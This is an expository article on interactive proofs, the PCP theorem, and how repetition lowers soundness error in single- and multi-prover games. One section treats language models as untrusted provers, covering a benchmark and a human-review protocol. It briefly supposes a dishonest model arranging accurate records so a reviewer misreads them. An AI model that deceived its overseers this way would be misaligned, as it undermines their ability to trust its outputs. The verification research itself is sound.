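A claim can have an interactive proof and still take a long time to prove. According to MIT, Shamir's prover can need at least $2^{S \log S}$ steps for a computation that uses memory $S$, even if the computation was quick. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this in 2008 with a protocol, known as GKR, for computations arranged as layers of simple operations. It applies sum-check to each layer in turn, from the output back to the input. The prover's time is polynomial in the total number of operations.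 The verifier's time grows mainly with the length of the input and the number of layers, so the protocol saves the verifier the most time when a large computation has few layers.

These protocols rely on exact arithmetic, but much scientific computing uses rounded numbers. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, explain that counting roots is then not enough, because a nonzero polynomial can be very close to zero at a random point. A prover could therefore shrink its error a little in each round without ever hitting a root. They adapted GKR to let both sides round their numbers, choosing the tolerances backwards from the input so that a large error in the output is likely to stay above the tolerance at every step. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is close enough to the exact answer, and with high probability it rejects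 any output beyond a larger distance. The protocol gives no guarantee for outputs between the two distances.

### The PCP theorem

Interactive proofs need a prover to answer questions. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a written text that the verifier checks by reading a few randomly chosen places. By the PCP theorem, every claim with a short conventional proof also has a PCP. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved the theorem in the early 1990s, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra.

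Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, state the theorem for three-colouring. The claim is that someone can colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. There are a verifier $V$, a constant $\gamma > 0$ and a text length that grows polynomially with $n$, such that for every graph with $n$ vertices:

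- **If the graph has such a colouring**, there is a text that $V$ accepts with probability 1.
- **If it has none**, $V$ rejects every text of that length with probability at least $\gamma$.

The verifier runs in polynomial time and tosses $O(\log n)$ coins, which is at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$. It reads $O(1)$ bits of the text, which is at most a fixed number however large the graph is. Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means that any claim with a short conventional proof can be translated into a claim about colouring some graph. The theorem therefore covers all such claims.

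The soundness error is $1-\gamma$, which may be close to 1 but doesn't increase as the claim gets longer. The verifier can lower it by taking more random samples of the same proof. If the proof were an ordinary colouring with a single bad edge among a million, checking one random edge would have a soundness error of 0.999999.

Stade (2026), in *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals*, describes an equivalent version that contrasts more clearly with the 1,000-step argument. A translation turns the original claim into a long list of conditions of the form "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", where each letter stands for a bit of the text or its opposite. If the claim is true, some text satisfies every condition, but if it is false, every text violates at least a fixed fraction of them. Stade reports that this fraction can be as close to one-eighth as the designer wants.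 It cannot exceed one-eighth when each condition involves three different bits, because only one of the eight settings of those bits violates the condition, so a random text violates one-eighth of the conditions on average.

Suppose every text for a false claim violates at least 12% of the conditions. The verifier then has a more than 99% chance of finding a violation if it checks just 37 random conditions, which requires reading at most 111 bits. This holds whether the list has a thousand conditions or a trillion. For the 1,000-step argument, the verifier needed 4,603 draws to reach the same probability, and it would need more for a longer argument with a single mistake.

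### How one error spreads

The constructions that Amireddy and colleagues build on encode the proof with polynomials, which spreads an error across many positions. For example, over the field with 101 elements, any four numbers determine a unique polynomial of degree at most 3 that takes those values at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The encoding lists this polynomial's values at all 101 points. If someone changes one of the four numbers, the new polynomial agrees with the old one at only three points, so 98 of the 101 values change.

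The same method works for longer lists. A list of 1,000 entries gives a polynomial of degree at most 999. Over a field with 100,003 elements, the encoding is about 100 times as long as the list, but changing one entry changes about 99% of the encoded values. A reader who compares the two versions at one random place is therefore almost certain to see a difference.

This is not yet a proof system, because the verifier has no correct version to compare with. It must instead test whether the encoded proof follows the rules. Suppose the text describes a polynomial $P$ whose values at 0, 1 and 2 show whether three steps of a proof are correct, with 0 meaning that the step is correct. $P$ is zero at all three points exactly when it is a multiple of $X(X-1)(X-2)$. The prover must therefore also supply a polynomial $Q$ such that

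$$P(X) = Q(X) \cdot X(X-1)(X-2).$$

If only the third step is wrong, $P(2)$ is not zero, but the right-hand side is zero at 2 whatever $Q$ is. The two sides are therefore different polynomials, and if their degree is at most 6, they agree at no more than 6 of the 101 points. A verifier that compares them at one random point detects the error with probability at least 95/101, even though it probably never checks the faulty step. Amireddy and colleagues use a version of this test with many variables.

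A dishonest prover might try to avoid the test by writing down values that do not come from any low-degree polynomial. To detect this, the verifier uses a second table, in which the prover gives, for each line through the space of inputs, the one-variable polynomial that the main text should follow along that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, then checks whether the line's polynomial and the main text give the same value there. If this test rejects with a small probability $\delta$, the main text must match a low-degree polynomial in all but a fraction $4\delta$ of places, provided the field is large enough for the degree.

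The prover could still corrupt the few values that matter most, so the verifier calculates each value it needs instead of reading it directly. It takes a random line through the point it wants, checks the line's polynomial against the main text at another random point on the line, and uses the polynomial to calculate the value. If only a small fraction of entries are corrupted, this procedure usually gives the right value or exposes the tampering.

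Each entry so far is a field element, and the number of bits needed to write one down grows with the field. The final construction therefore encodes the entries again as bits. This lowers the share of places that reveal an error from nearly all to a smaller constant, which is enough for the theorem.

The check works only if the prover finishes the text before the verifier chooses where to look. Any single condition "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" is easy to satisfy by setting one bit, so a prover who knew which 37 conditions the verifier would read could usually satisfy all of them and ignore the rest. The text must also stay fixed while the verifier reads it. The guarantee covers only fixed texts, so it would not apply if someone could rewrite a bit after seeing which others the verifier had asked for. In the standard definition, the verifier uses only the claim and its coin flips to choose every place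 it will read, before reading any of the text.

The theorem's original proof was notoriously complicated, but researchers have since made it much simpler. Amireddy and colleagues describe the verifier and the honest prover in about a page of pseudocode each, and their proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics from October 2026 includes a Lean proof by another route. The encoded texts have become shorter too. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) constructs PCPs whose length is only slightly more than proportional to that of the original problem. The verifier reads two symbols, and the soundness error can be any constant above 0.

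### Language models as provers

Since soundness holds for every prover, a verifier can use these protocols with an AI system that it doesn't trust. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested how well language models play the prover's part. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, dates from November 2026 and has 100 cases from 15 families of problems, in three tiers:

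- **Tier 1** has 36 cases in which the model sends a single certificate, such as a solution to a scheduling-like puzzle, and the verifier checks all of it.
- **Tier 2** has 40 cases with randomised protocols. They include sum-check, GKR and the proof that two graphs differ.
- **Tier 3** has 24 cases that use practical checking tools: Lean for mathematics, Dafny for programs and DRAT for proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

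All six randomised protocols in Tier 2 have a soundness error below $2^{-23}$, or about one in eight million. The graph protocol reaches $2^{-24}$ by using 24 hidden coins. The sum-check cases have up to 400 variables, with degree at most 5 in each, over a field with $2^{61}-1$ elements, so the formula above bounds their soundness error by $2{,}000/(2^{61}-1)$, which is less than $2^{-50}$. Five of the protocols always accept an honest prover, and the sixth rejects one with probability below $10^{-10}$.

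Each model worked as an agent that could write and run code, with ten minutes and one attempt per case. The table gives the number of cases passed. DeepSeek V4 Pro appears twice because the researchers ran it with two sets of agent software.

| Model | Tier 1 (of 36) | Tier 2 (of 40) | Tier 3 (of 24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
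| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek Harness) | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Codex) | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

These scores measure whether a model can convince a sound verifier of a true claim, not how often it could pass off a false one. Every scored case has a true claim for the model to prove, so a failure means the model did not find the answer or did not defend it properly. In the sum-check cases, the model must compute the sum itself. If it gets the sum wrong, it defends a false claim, which the verifier should reject.

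Many failures had little to do with mathematics. Shu and colleagues found faults such as malformed messages or losing track of the conversation in 45% of GPT-5.6-Terra's Tier 2 runs and 17.5% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Terra passed 9 of the 40 cases without help, 14 with practical advice about carrying out the protocol, and 22 with an expert's explanation of how each case was built. The help made Terra a better prover but didn't change the limit on the chance of accepting a false claim.

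Shu and colleagues also propose a test, not used for any of their scores, in which a model tries to prove a claim in one session and its negation in another. The model would get credit only if the verifier accepted exactly one of them. A model that could not prove the true side could earn credit only by getting the false side accepted, which is extremely unlikely because the soundness error is so small. The evaluator would not need to know the answer beforehand, so the test could include open problems. For example, they suggest asking whether there is a Conway 99-graph, a highly regular graph with 99 vertices.

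## Repeating a check against one prover

A verifier can turn a weak check into a strong one by running it many times. The bound of $2^{-m}$ for $m$ rounds of the graph protocol comes from multiplying the soundness errors of the rounds, as if the rounds were independent. But a prover remembers earlier rounds and can change its strategy in response, so the multiplication needs a proof.

### The product rule

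In sequential repetition, the verifier runs a protocol again from the start, with fresh coins, after the previous run has ended. Suppose it runs $k$ rounds and accepts only if the prover passes all of them. Let $E_i$ be the event that a prover with a false claim passes round $i$. The chain rule of probability, which holds for any events, gives

$$\Pr(E_1 \wedge \dots \wedge E_k) = \Pr(E_1)\cdot\Pr(E_2 \mid E_1)\cdots\Pr(E_k \mid E_1 \wedge \dots \wedge E_{k-1}).$$

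Suppose also that, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the false claim passes the next round with probability at most $e$. Then every factor on the right is at most $e$, so the product is at most $e^k$. A claim that passes all $k$ rounds therefore has severity at least $1-e^k$. To get $e^k$ below 0.001, the verifier needs 10 rounds if $e$ is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99.

The rule doesn't require the results of the rounds to be independent. A prover in the graph protocol could guess until its first mistake and then fail every later round on purpose. Its chance of passing round 2 is 1/2 if it passed round 1 and 0 if it failed, so the second result depends on the first. It still passes all ten rounds with probability $2^{-10}$, which is consistent with the rule.

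But the bound must hold after every history of earlier rounds, not just on average. Suppose a verifier tosses its coin once and uses the result in all ten rounds. A prover that always replies 0 passes each round, taken alone, with probability 1/2. It also passes all ten with probability 1/2, because passing the first round guarantees passing the rest.

If the verifier uses fresh coins in each round, a soundness bound of $e$ on a single run also applies to every round, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Vasudevan (2021), in *Resources in Interactive Proofs*, proves this by contradiction. Suppose some prover, having passed the first $k-1$ rounds, could pass round $k$ with probability above $e$. A second prover, facing only one run, could first simulate both the prover and the verifier for $k-1$ rounds, repeating the simulation until every round passed. It could then treat its run with the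 real verifier as round $k$ and pass with probability above $e$, which contradicts the soundness of a single run. The simulation could take an enormous amount of time, but soundness covers provers with unlimited time.

### Checks that sometimes fail true claims

Requiring a claim to pass every round works well if true claims always pass. If a true claim passes each round with probability 2/3, it has only a 0.03% chance of passing 20 in a row. The verifier can instead accept a claim that passes more than half the rounds.

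Suppose a true claim passes each round with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. Either way, the majority gives the wrong verdict only if the share of passes is at least 1/6 away from what the verifier should expect. Hoeffding's inequality says that in $m$ independent rounds, the share of passes misses its expected value by $g$ or more in a given direction with probability at most $e^{-2g^2m}$, where $e$ is now the constant 2.718…. With $g = 1/6$ and $m = 125$,

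$$e^{-2 \cdot 125/36} \approx 0.00096,$$

so 125 rounds bring both errors below 0.001.

An adaptive prover's passes are not independent, but it can do no better than a prover that passes each round independently with probability 1/3. Suppose each round is decided by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and the false claim passes if the number is below the prover's current chance of passing, which is never above 1/3. Suppose also that a second player passes whenever the same number is below 1/3. The second player passes every round that the prover passes, and its rounds are independent, so Hoeffding's bound for the second player also applies to the prover. The binomial sum for the noisy graph protocol was calculated as if a dishonest prover guessed independently each round, and the same comparison justifies this.

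Hoeffding's bound is generous. An exact binomial calculation puts each error at about 0.00006 after 125 rounds, and 81 rounds would be enough for 0.001. The number of rounds depends mostly on how far apart the two pass probabilities are:

| True claim passes, at least | False claim passes, at most | Rounds that bring both errors below 0.001 (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 125 |
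| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1,382 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 34,539 |

Dividing the gap by ten multiplies the number of repetitions needed by about a hundred. Gutoski therefore calls a pair of errors "reasonable" only if the gap shrinks no faster than one over some polynomial in the length of the claim. If it shrank exponentially, a verifier could do almost as well by ignoring the prover and tossing a coin. Gutoski also reports that any interactive proof with reasonable errors can be replaced by one that never rejects a true claim from an honest prover. This takes a different protocol, not just repetition of the original, but the product rule then applies to the new protocol and the verifier doesn't need a majority.

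### Asking all the questions at once

In parallel repetition, the verifier runs many copies of a protocol at once, so the conversation has no more turns than a single run. The prover sees all the questions in a round before it answers any of them. The proof of the product rule no longer works, because the answer in the first copy can depend on the question in the second.

This freedom does not help a single prover with unlimited computing power. Suppose the verifier sends one of two equally likely questions. If the prover gives the best possible answers, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability 0.8 on the easy question and 0.2 on the hard one, so the soundness error is 0.5. Two parallel copies have four equally likely pairs of questions. For any given pair, the verdict in each copy depends only on the answer in that copy and the verifier's independent hidden coins for it, so the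 prover does best by giving the best answer in each. The probabilities that the verifier accepts in both copies are then 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 for the four pairs. Their average is 0.25, exactly $0.5^2$.

Goldreich (2025), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, extends this reasoning to conversations of any length. Picture a tree of every possible conversation and work backwards from the end:

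1. A finished conversation has the value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.
2. Where the verifier speaks next, the value is the average over its possible messages, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Where the prover speaks next, the value is the highest that any message leads to.

The value at the start is the best chance any prover has of being accepted. In the tree for $k$ parallel copies, the value at every point is the product of the values in the $k$ separate trees. This holds for finished conversations because the verifier accepts only if all copies do. It holds at the verifier's turns because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and at the prover's turns because a product of non-negative numbers is largest when each factor is as large as possible. The soundness error of $k$ copies is therefore exactly $e^k$, where $e$ is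 the error of one copy. If the copies concern different claims, their separate errors multiply.

Thresholds are harder to analyze because a prover that needs to pass only a majority of copies might gain by sacrificing some to help others. Goldreich handles this with a theorem by Alessandro Panconesi and Aravind Srinivasan. If, for every group of $j$ copies, the chance of passing them all is at most $e^j$, then Hoeffding's bound applies to the number of passes as if the copies were independent. The product rule for parallel copies guarantees this condition, so the same bound holds for 125 copies run at once as for 125 rounds run in turn.

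Goldreich conjectures that playing each copy separately is the best strategy against a majority rule. Molina (2011), in *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions*, had already proved this for non-quantum messages, showing that the best chance of passing at least $t$ of $k$ copies is the binomial sum for independent play. The backward argument also gives this result. The chance of at least $t$ passes is linear in each copy's pass probability, so the averaging steps still hold. It also never falls when one of those probabilities rises, so the prover should still maximise each.

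The result depends on the messages being classical. *Hedging bets with correlated quantum strategies* (Molina and Watrous, 2011) describes a test with quantum messages that a prover can pass with probability at most about 0.85. If the prover played two copies separately, it would fail both about 2% of the time. By acting on the two messages jointly, it can pass exactly one copy every time. Its best chance of passing both is still the square of 0.85. The product rule therefore still holds in this quantum setting, but a verifier that counts passes cannot assume the binomial sum. Even with classical messages, the product rule for parallel copies can fail when there are several provers, or when soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

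### A person who questions a language model

A verifier that asks everything at once cannot choose questions based on earlier answers or stop early. People who question a language model usually want to do both. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when people can do this and still bound the soundness error. The model is the prover and may use any strategy. The verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes and has time for a limited number of rounds.

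In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule with ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and none of the 45 pairs of sessions may clash over a room or over a speaker. That makes $10 + 2 \times 45 = 100$ requirements. In each round the organiser draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose the organiser draws the requirement that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. If Lee's half-hour keynote starts at 10:00 and the panel starts at 10:15, the check should fail whatever the model says.

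A schedule with a conflict violates at least one requirement, so a correctly executed check passes it with probability at most $q = 0.99$. The draws are fresh and the list and records do not change, so this holds after every history. The organiser may also make a mistake. Let $c$ be a lower bound on the probability of carrying out a check correctly, whatever has happened before and whatever the model has just replied. A false claim then fails with probability at least $c(1-q)$, so it passes with probability at most

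$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

This allows for the worst case, in which every botched check ends in a pass. With $c = 0.9$, $\bar q$ is 0.991.

The organiser keeps a running score, which Zhang and colleagues call the evidence value. It starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. A failed check sets it to 0 and ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest allowed chance of accepting a false claim. If the rounds run out first, the organiser rejects the claim.

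For $\delta = 0.05$, the score has to reach 20. Each passed check multiplies it by only about 1.009, so the organiser needs 332 passes. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far less work. The schedule is an ordinary list, with no encoding to spread an error across it, so a check can easily miss a single conflict, just as it can miss the single bad step in the 1,000-step argument.

An organiser would also want to follow up suspicious answers. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as a fixed share of the questions is still drawn at random and the model cannot tell which ones those are. The follow-up questions may well find conflicts, but they add no guaranteed evidence. If only one question in five is drawn at random, $\bar q$ rises to 0.9982 and the organiser needs 1,663 passes.

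### Stopping at any time

Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching the threshold, however the model adapts. Let $M$ be the score before some round. If the claim is false, the expected score after the round is

$$\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{history}) \cdot \frac{M}{\bar q} \;\le\; \bar q \cdot \frac{M}{\bar q} = M.$$

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, whatever has happened so far. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. The limit on the Bayes factor in the noisy graph protocol was a case of this inequality. The inequality holds because, if we freeze the value as soon as it reaches $1/\delta$, its expected final value is still at most 1. If the value freezes with probability $p$, those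 runs alone contribute at least $p/\delta$ to the expected value, so $p$ is at most $\delta$.

Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment chosen in advance, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as extending it to all moments at once. We can also think of the score as a gambler's wealth, an idea that *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces back to Ville's work of 1939. The organiser starts with one pound and bets everything on a pass each time, at odds that would be fair if false claims passed with probability $\bar q$. When the claim is false, the bets are either fair or unfavourable to the organiser, so the chance of ever turning one pound into twenty is at most one in twenty.

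If every check had the same $\bar q$, the product rule would give this result without a supermartingale, because the score reaches $1/\delta$ exactly when $\bar q^{\,n}$ falls to $\delta$. The theorem is more useful when the checks change along the way. Three passes with bounds of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 multiply the score by 2, 4 and 2.5, which takes it to 20. The reviewer does not have to plan the checks or their number in advance, but must set the bound for each check before its round begins. The reviewer may also give up at any point, if this counts as a rejection.

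An accepted claim has therefore passed a test with a severity of at least $1-\delta$. As with primality tests, this severity is not the probability that the claim is true.

### What repetition costs a true claim

Every extra round gives a true claim another chance to fail. The model may cite the wrong record, or the person may misread the right one. Let $a$ be a lower bound on the probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply, again after any history. A true claim then passes each round with probability at least $ac$. If reaching the threshold takes $n$ passes, and the reviewer has time for them, Zhang and colleagues guarantee acceptance with probability at least $(ac)^n$.

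Matrix multiplication provides an example with a much stronger check than the schedule's. Suppose a model gives $C$ as the product of two square tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$. In a check devised by Rusins Freivalds, the reviewer picks a random column $t$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$, which takes far less arithmetic than computing the whole product. If $C$ has a wrong entry in its third column, changing the third number in $t$ from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can match for at most one of those two values. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most $q = 0.5$.

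Suppose the reviewer is right 97% of the time and the model's replies are adequate 97% of the time. Then $\bar q = 1 - 0.97 \times 0.5 = 0.515$ and $ac = 0.9409$.

| Passes required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.0096 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.54 |

Getting the first error below 0.01 takes seven rounds, which lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim to about 0.65. No number of rounds can keep that chance at 90% with the error below 0.01 unless both 97% figures rise to about 99.3%. In general, the limit on false acceptances sets a minimum number of rounds and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum, and the minimum can exceed the maximum. The schedule is an extreme case. Even if the model's replies are always adequate, the guaranteed chance of accepting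 a true claim after 332 checks at 90% accuracy is less than one in a quadrillion.

Rejecting at the first failure causes much of this problem. If the same bounds also hold after failed checks, the reviewer could run 20 rounds and accept with at least 16 passes. By the binomial sums, a false claim would then have at most a 0.9% chance of being accepted, and a true claim at least a 99% chance. This takes 13 more rounds, and the rule is harder to defend in an individual case. If the reviewer has made no mistake, a failed check on an adequate reply proves that the product is wrong, and this rule could overlook up to four such proofs.

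Repeating an easy check can still be better than doing a hard one once. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a product of 20 × 20 tables, both requiring the same total effort. They want to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Multiplying the tables in full would be conclusive if done correctly, but they assume the reviewer does so with probability 0.938, so a false claim could pass up to 6.2% of the time. Five of Freivalds' checks lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept a true claim at least 91% of the time. The advantage depends on how hard the full multiplication is for the reviewer, since full multiplication also meets both targets if they halve its assumed difficulty.

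The reviewer's accuracy, $c$, is the least certain number in these calculations. Algebra gives the 0.5 in Freivalds' check and counting gives the 0.99 for the schedule, but $c$ has no comparable derivation. Zhang and colleagues have not tested people on such checks, and in their simulations a second language model replaces the reviewer. An average success rate from a trial would not be enough, because the product rule needs a bound that holds after every history of earlier rounds. A reviewer may be less careful in the seventh round than in the first, and a dishonest model could lay out accurate records so that they are easy to misread.

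## When repetition lowers the error slowly or not at all

When a verifier questions several provers, or relies on a prover having limited computing power, a false claim is sometimes as likely to pass many parallel copies of a protocol as it is to pass one.

### Why a verifier might question two provers

A prover might falsely claim that five nodes in a ring can be coloured red and blue so that neighbours always differ. The colours would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with an odd number of nodes. But a verifier who asks a single prover for the colours of two neighbours will never detect that the claim is false, because the prover can always reply "red" and "blue".

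A PCP verifier avoids this problem because the proof is fixed before the verifier asks anything. Two provers who cannot communicate provide much the same protection. They may agree on any plan beforehand, but each can respond only to its own question, so each is in effect a fixed table of answers.

In one version of the odd cycle game, the verifier asks the first prover for the colour of a random node and asks the second, with equal probability, about the same node or the next one clockwise. It accepts if the colours match when the nodes are the same, or differ when the nodes are neighbours. On a five-node ring there are ten equally likely pairs of questions. The provers cannot pass all ten, because they would have to share a colouring in which all neighbours differ, and two colours are not enough for that on an odd ring. They can pass nine by both using the colouring red, blue, red, blue,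 red, in which only the last and first nodes are neighbours with the same colour.

Researchers call such a protocol a game and the provers its players. The game's value is the players' best chance of being accepted. When the claim is false, the value is at most the soundness error. The five-node game has a value of 0.9, and the same reasoning gives a value of $1-1/(2m)$ for any odd number $m$ of nodes.

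### Feige's game

Researchers first conjectured that $n$ parallel copies of a game with value $v$ would have value at most $v^n$. Holenstein recounts in *Parallel Repetition* that Fortnow found a counterexample, and that Uriel Feige then constructed a game in which players can win two parallel copies with the same probability as one.

In Feige's game, each of two players receives a random bit and then names a player and a bit. They win if both name the same player and both give the bit that player received. They can win half the time if both always name player 1, player 1 gives the bit they received, and player 2 guesses 0.

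No strategy does better. We only need to consider players who follow fixed rules, since a random strategy is a mixture of these. If the players agree on a name for all four combinations of bits, they must always name the same player, say player 1. Player 2 then has to guess player 1's bit, which it knows nothing about, so they win at most half the time. Otherwise, at least one player's choice of name depends on its bit, or the two always disagree. In each of these cases, the names match for at most two of the four combinations, so the players again win at most half the time.

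With two parallel copies, each player receives two bits, and the players can answer as follows:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 answers | "player 1", with player 1's first bit | "player 2", with player 1's first bit |
| Player 2 answers | "player 1", with player 2's second bit | "player 2", with player 2's second bit |

In copy 1, the players need player 1's first bit, which player 1 knows and player 2 guesses. In copy 2, they need player 2's second bit, which player 2 knows and player 1 guesses. Both guesses are right if player 1's first bit equals player 2's second bit, and both are wrong otherwise. The players therefore win both copies with probability 1/2 and otherwise lose both. Each copy alone still has a pass rate of 1/2, but winning one guarantees winning the other.

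A single prover could not gain anything by linking its answers across copies, since its best answer in one copy never depends on the questions in another. With two players, each chooses without seeing the other's questions. A player's best answer in one copy depends on how the other player answers there, and that answer can depend on questions from the other copy.

More copies do eventually help the verifier. *Guess your neighbor's input* (Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues, 2025) shows that the value is 5/16 for three copies and $2^{-n/2}$ for any even number $n$. The best three-copy strategy it describes wins the first two copies only 5/16 of the time, but whenever it does, it also wins the third. For twenty copies the value is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand, whereas the product rule would have given about one in a million.

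Players who cannot communicate can still correlate their answers if they share entangled quantum particles. Schmidt and colleagues proved that players sharing such particles can win one copy of the game with probability 9/16, although their best chance of winning two copies is still 1/2.

### Raz's theorem

Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that parallel repetition always works in the end for two players. Raz, in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, states the theorem for a game with value at most $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1/2. The value of $n$ parallel copies is then at most

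$$(1-\varepsilon^c)^{\Omega(n/s)}.$$

Here $s$ is roughly the combined length of the two answers in bits, $c$ is a constant that is the same for all games, and $\Omega(n/s)$ means at least a fixed multiple of $n/s$. The chance of winning every copy therefore falls exponentially, but more slowly if the original game is easy to win or its answers are long.

Holenstein's simplified proof shows where these limits come from. Suppose the players have a strategy for $n$ copies, and consider the event that they win some particular group of copies. If this event is not too unlikely, knowing that it happened changes the odds of the questions in most of the remaining copies only slightly. Two players facing a single game could then do the following:

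1. They use random numbers agreed in advance to imagine a session of $n$ copies in which that group has already been won.
2. Each player puts its real question into one of the remaining copies and fills in the rest of its own imagined questions.
3. Each gives the answer that the $n$-copy strategy prescribes for the real question.

Their chance of winning cannot exceed the value of the single game, and it is almost the same as the strategy's chance of winning that copy after winning the group. At least one remaining copy must therefore still be nearly as hard as a fresh one. Repeating the argument copy by copy gives the exponential bound. In Feige's game, winning copy 1 makes winning copy 2 certain. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some hard copy remains when $n$ is large enough.

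Answer length matters because the players must also imagine their answers in the copies they have won, and long answers can reveal a lot about the other questions. This dependence cannot be removed for games in general. Holenstein describes games by Feige and Oleg Verbitsky whose value is at most 3/4 for one copy but still at least 1/8 after a number of repetitions that grows with the number of possible answers.

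The guaranteed rate can be very slow. Raz's original proof gave $c = 32$, which Holenstein reduced to 3 with the explicit bound

$$\left(1-\frac{(1-v)^3}{6000}\right)^{n/\log_2(|A||B|)},$$

where $v$ is the value of one copy and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of possible answers for the two players. For the five-node ring, $v$ is 0.9 and each player has two possible answers, so it takes about 83 million copies to guarantee a value below 0.001. The product rule would have required 66.

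Better bounds exist for projection games, in which one player's answer leaves at most one acceptable answer for the other. The odd cycle game is a projection game. *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* reproduces a bound by Irit Dinur and David Steurer that does not depend on answer length and reduces the 83 million to about 10,000.

Projection games are important because a PCP verifier that reads two places in a text is much like a verifier that questions two provers. The PCP theorem provides games whose value is 1 for true claims and at most some constant below 1 for false ones. Repeating such a game a fixed number of times brings the value for false claims below any chosen positive constant. Raz reports that this result is the starting point for many proofs that approximate solutions are hard to find.

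### Why the fastest rate is impossible

Raz used the odd cycle game in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* (2008) to show that $\varepsilon$ cannot replace $\varepsilon^c$ in his theorem. Researchers had hoped for this replacement, which would have made the rate almost as good as the product rule except for the effect of answer length.

If the players treated $n$ copies separately, their chance of failing at least one would be about $n/(2m)$ as long as $n$ is much smaller than $m$. Raz gave a strategy that keeps this chance to at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}/m$. The number of copies needed to halve the players' chance of success therefore grows with the square of the ring's length. A ring a hundred times longer needs roughly ten thousand times as many copies, whereas separate play would require only about a hundred times as many.

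In every copy the players have to put a clash somewhere on the ring. Each knows that the other's question is at most one step from its own, so each would like to put the clash away from its own question. If they put it in different places, however, their colourings may not match. They reduce this risk by choosing the clashes for all $n$ copies together, using shared random numbers and probabilities that change gradually with the distance from the question. Questions one step apart lead to nearly the same probabilities, so the players usually make the same choices. The differences between their probabilities partly cancel across the copies, as random errors do, so the chance of a mismatch grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and not with $n$.

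*Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games*, by Boaz Barak and colleagues, extends Raz's result from the odd cycle game to a wide class of games in which each answer by one player leaves exactly one acceptable answer for the other. But the verifier can sometimes change the game before repeating it. Moshkovitz's *Parallel Repetition From Fortification* gives a simple transformation after which repetition lowers the value according to the product rule, apart from an added error that the designer can make as small as they like.

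### Three or more players

Researchers do not know whether parallel repetition always lowers the value exponentially for games with three or more players. The only bound that covers every such game comes from the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about patterns in long words.

Suppose a game has $q$ equally likely sets of questions, numbered 1 to $q$. The questions for $n$ copies then form a word of $n$ numbers. A combinatorial line is a group of $q$ words made from a template by filling all its blanks with 1, then all with 2, and so on up to $q$. For $q=3$, the template 1\_2\_ gives the words 1121, 1222 and 1323.

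If the players had a strategy that won on every word of some line, they could win a single copy with certainty. Each player would put its real question in the blanks, use the template's questions everywhere else, and give the answer that the strategy prescribes for one of the blanks. No strategy can win with certainty when the single game has a value below 1, so the words on which the players win cannot contain a line. By the density Hales–Jewett theorem, the fraction of all words that a set without a line can contain tends to 0 as $n$ grows, and so does the value of the repeated game.

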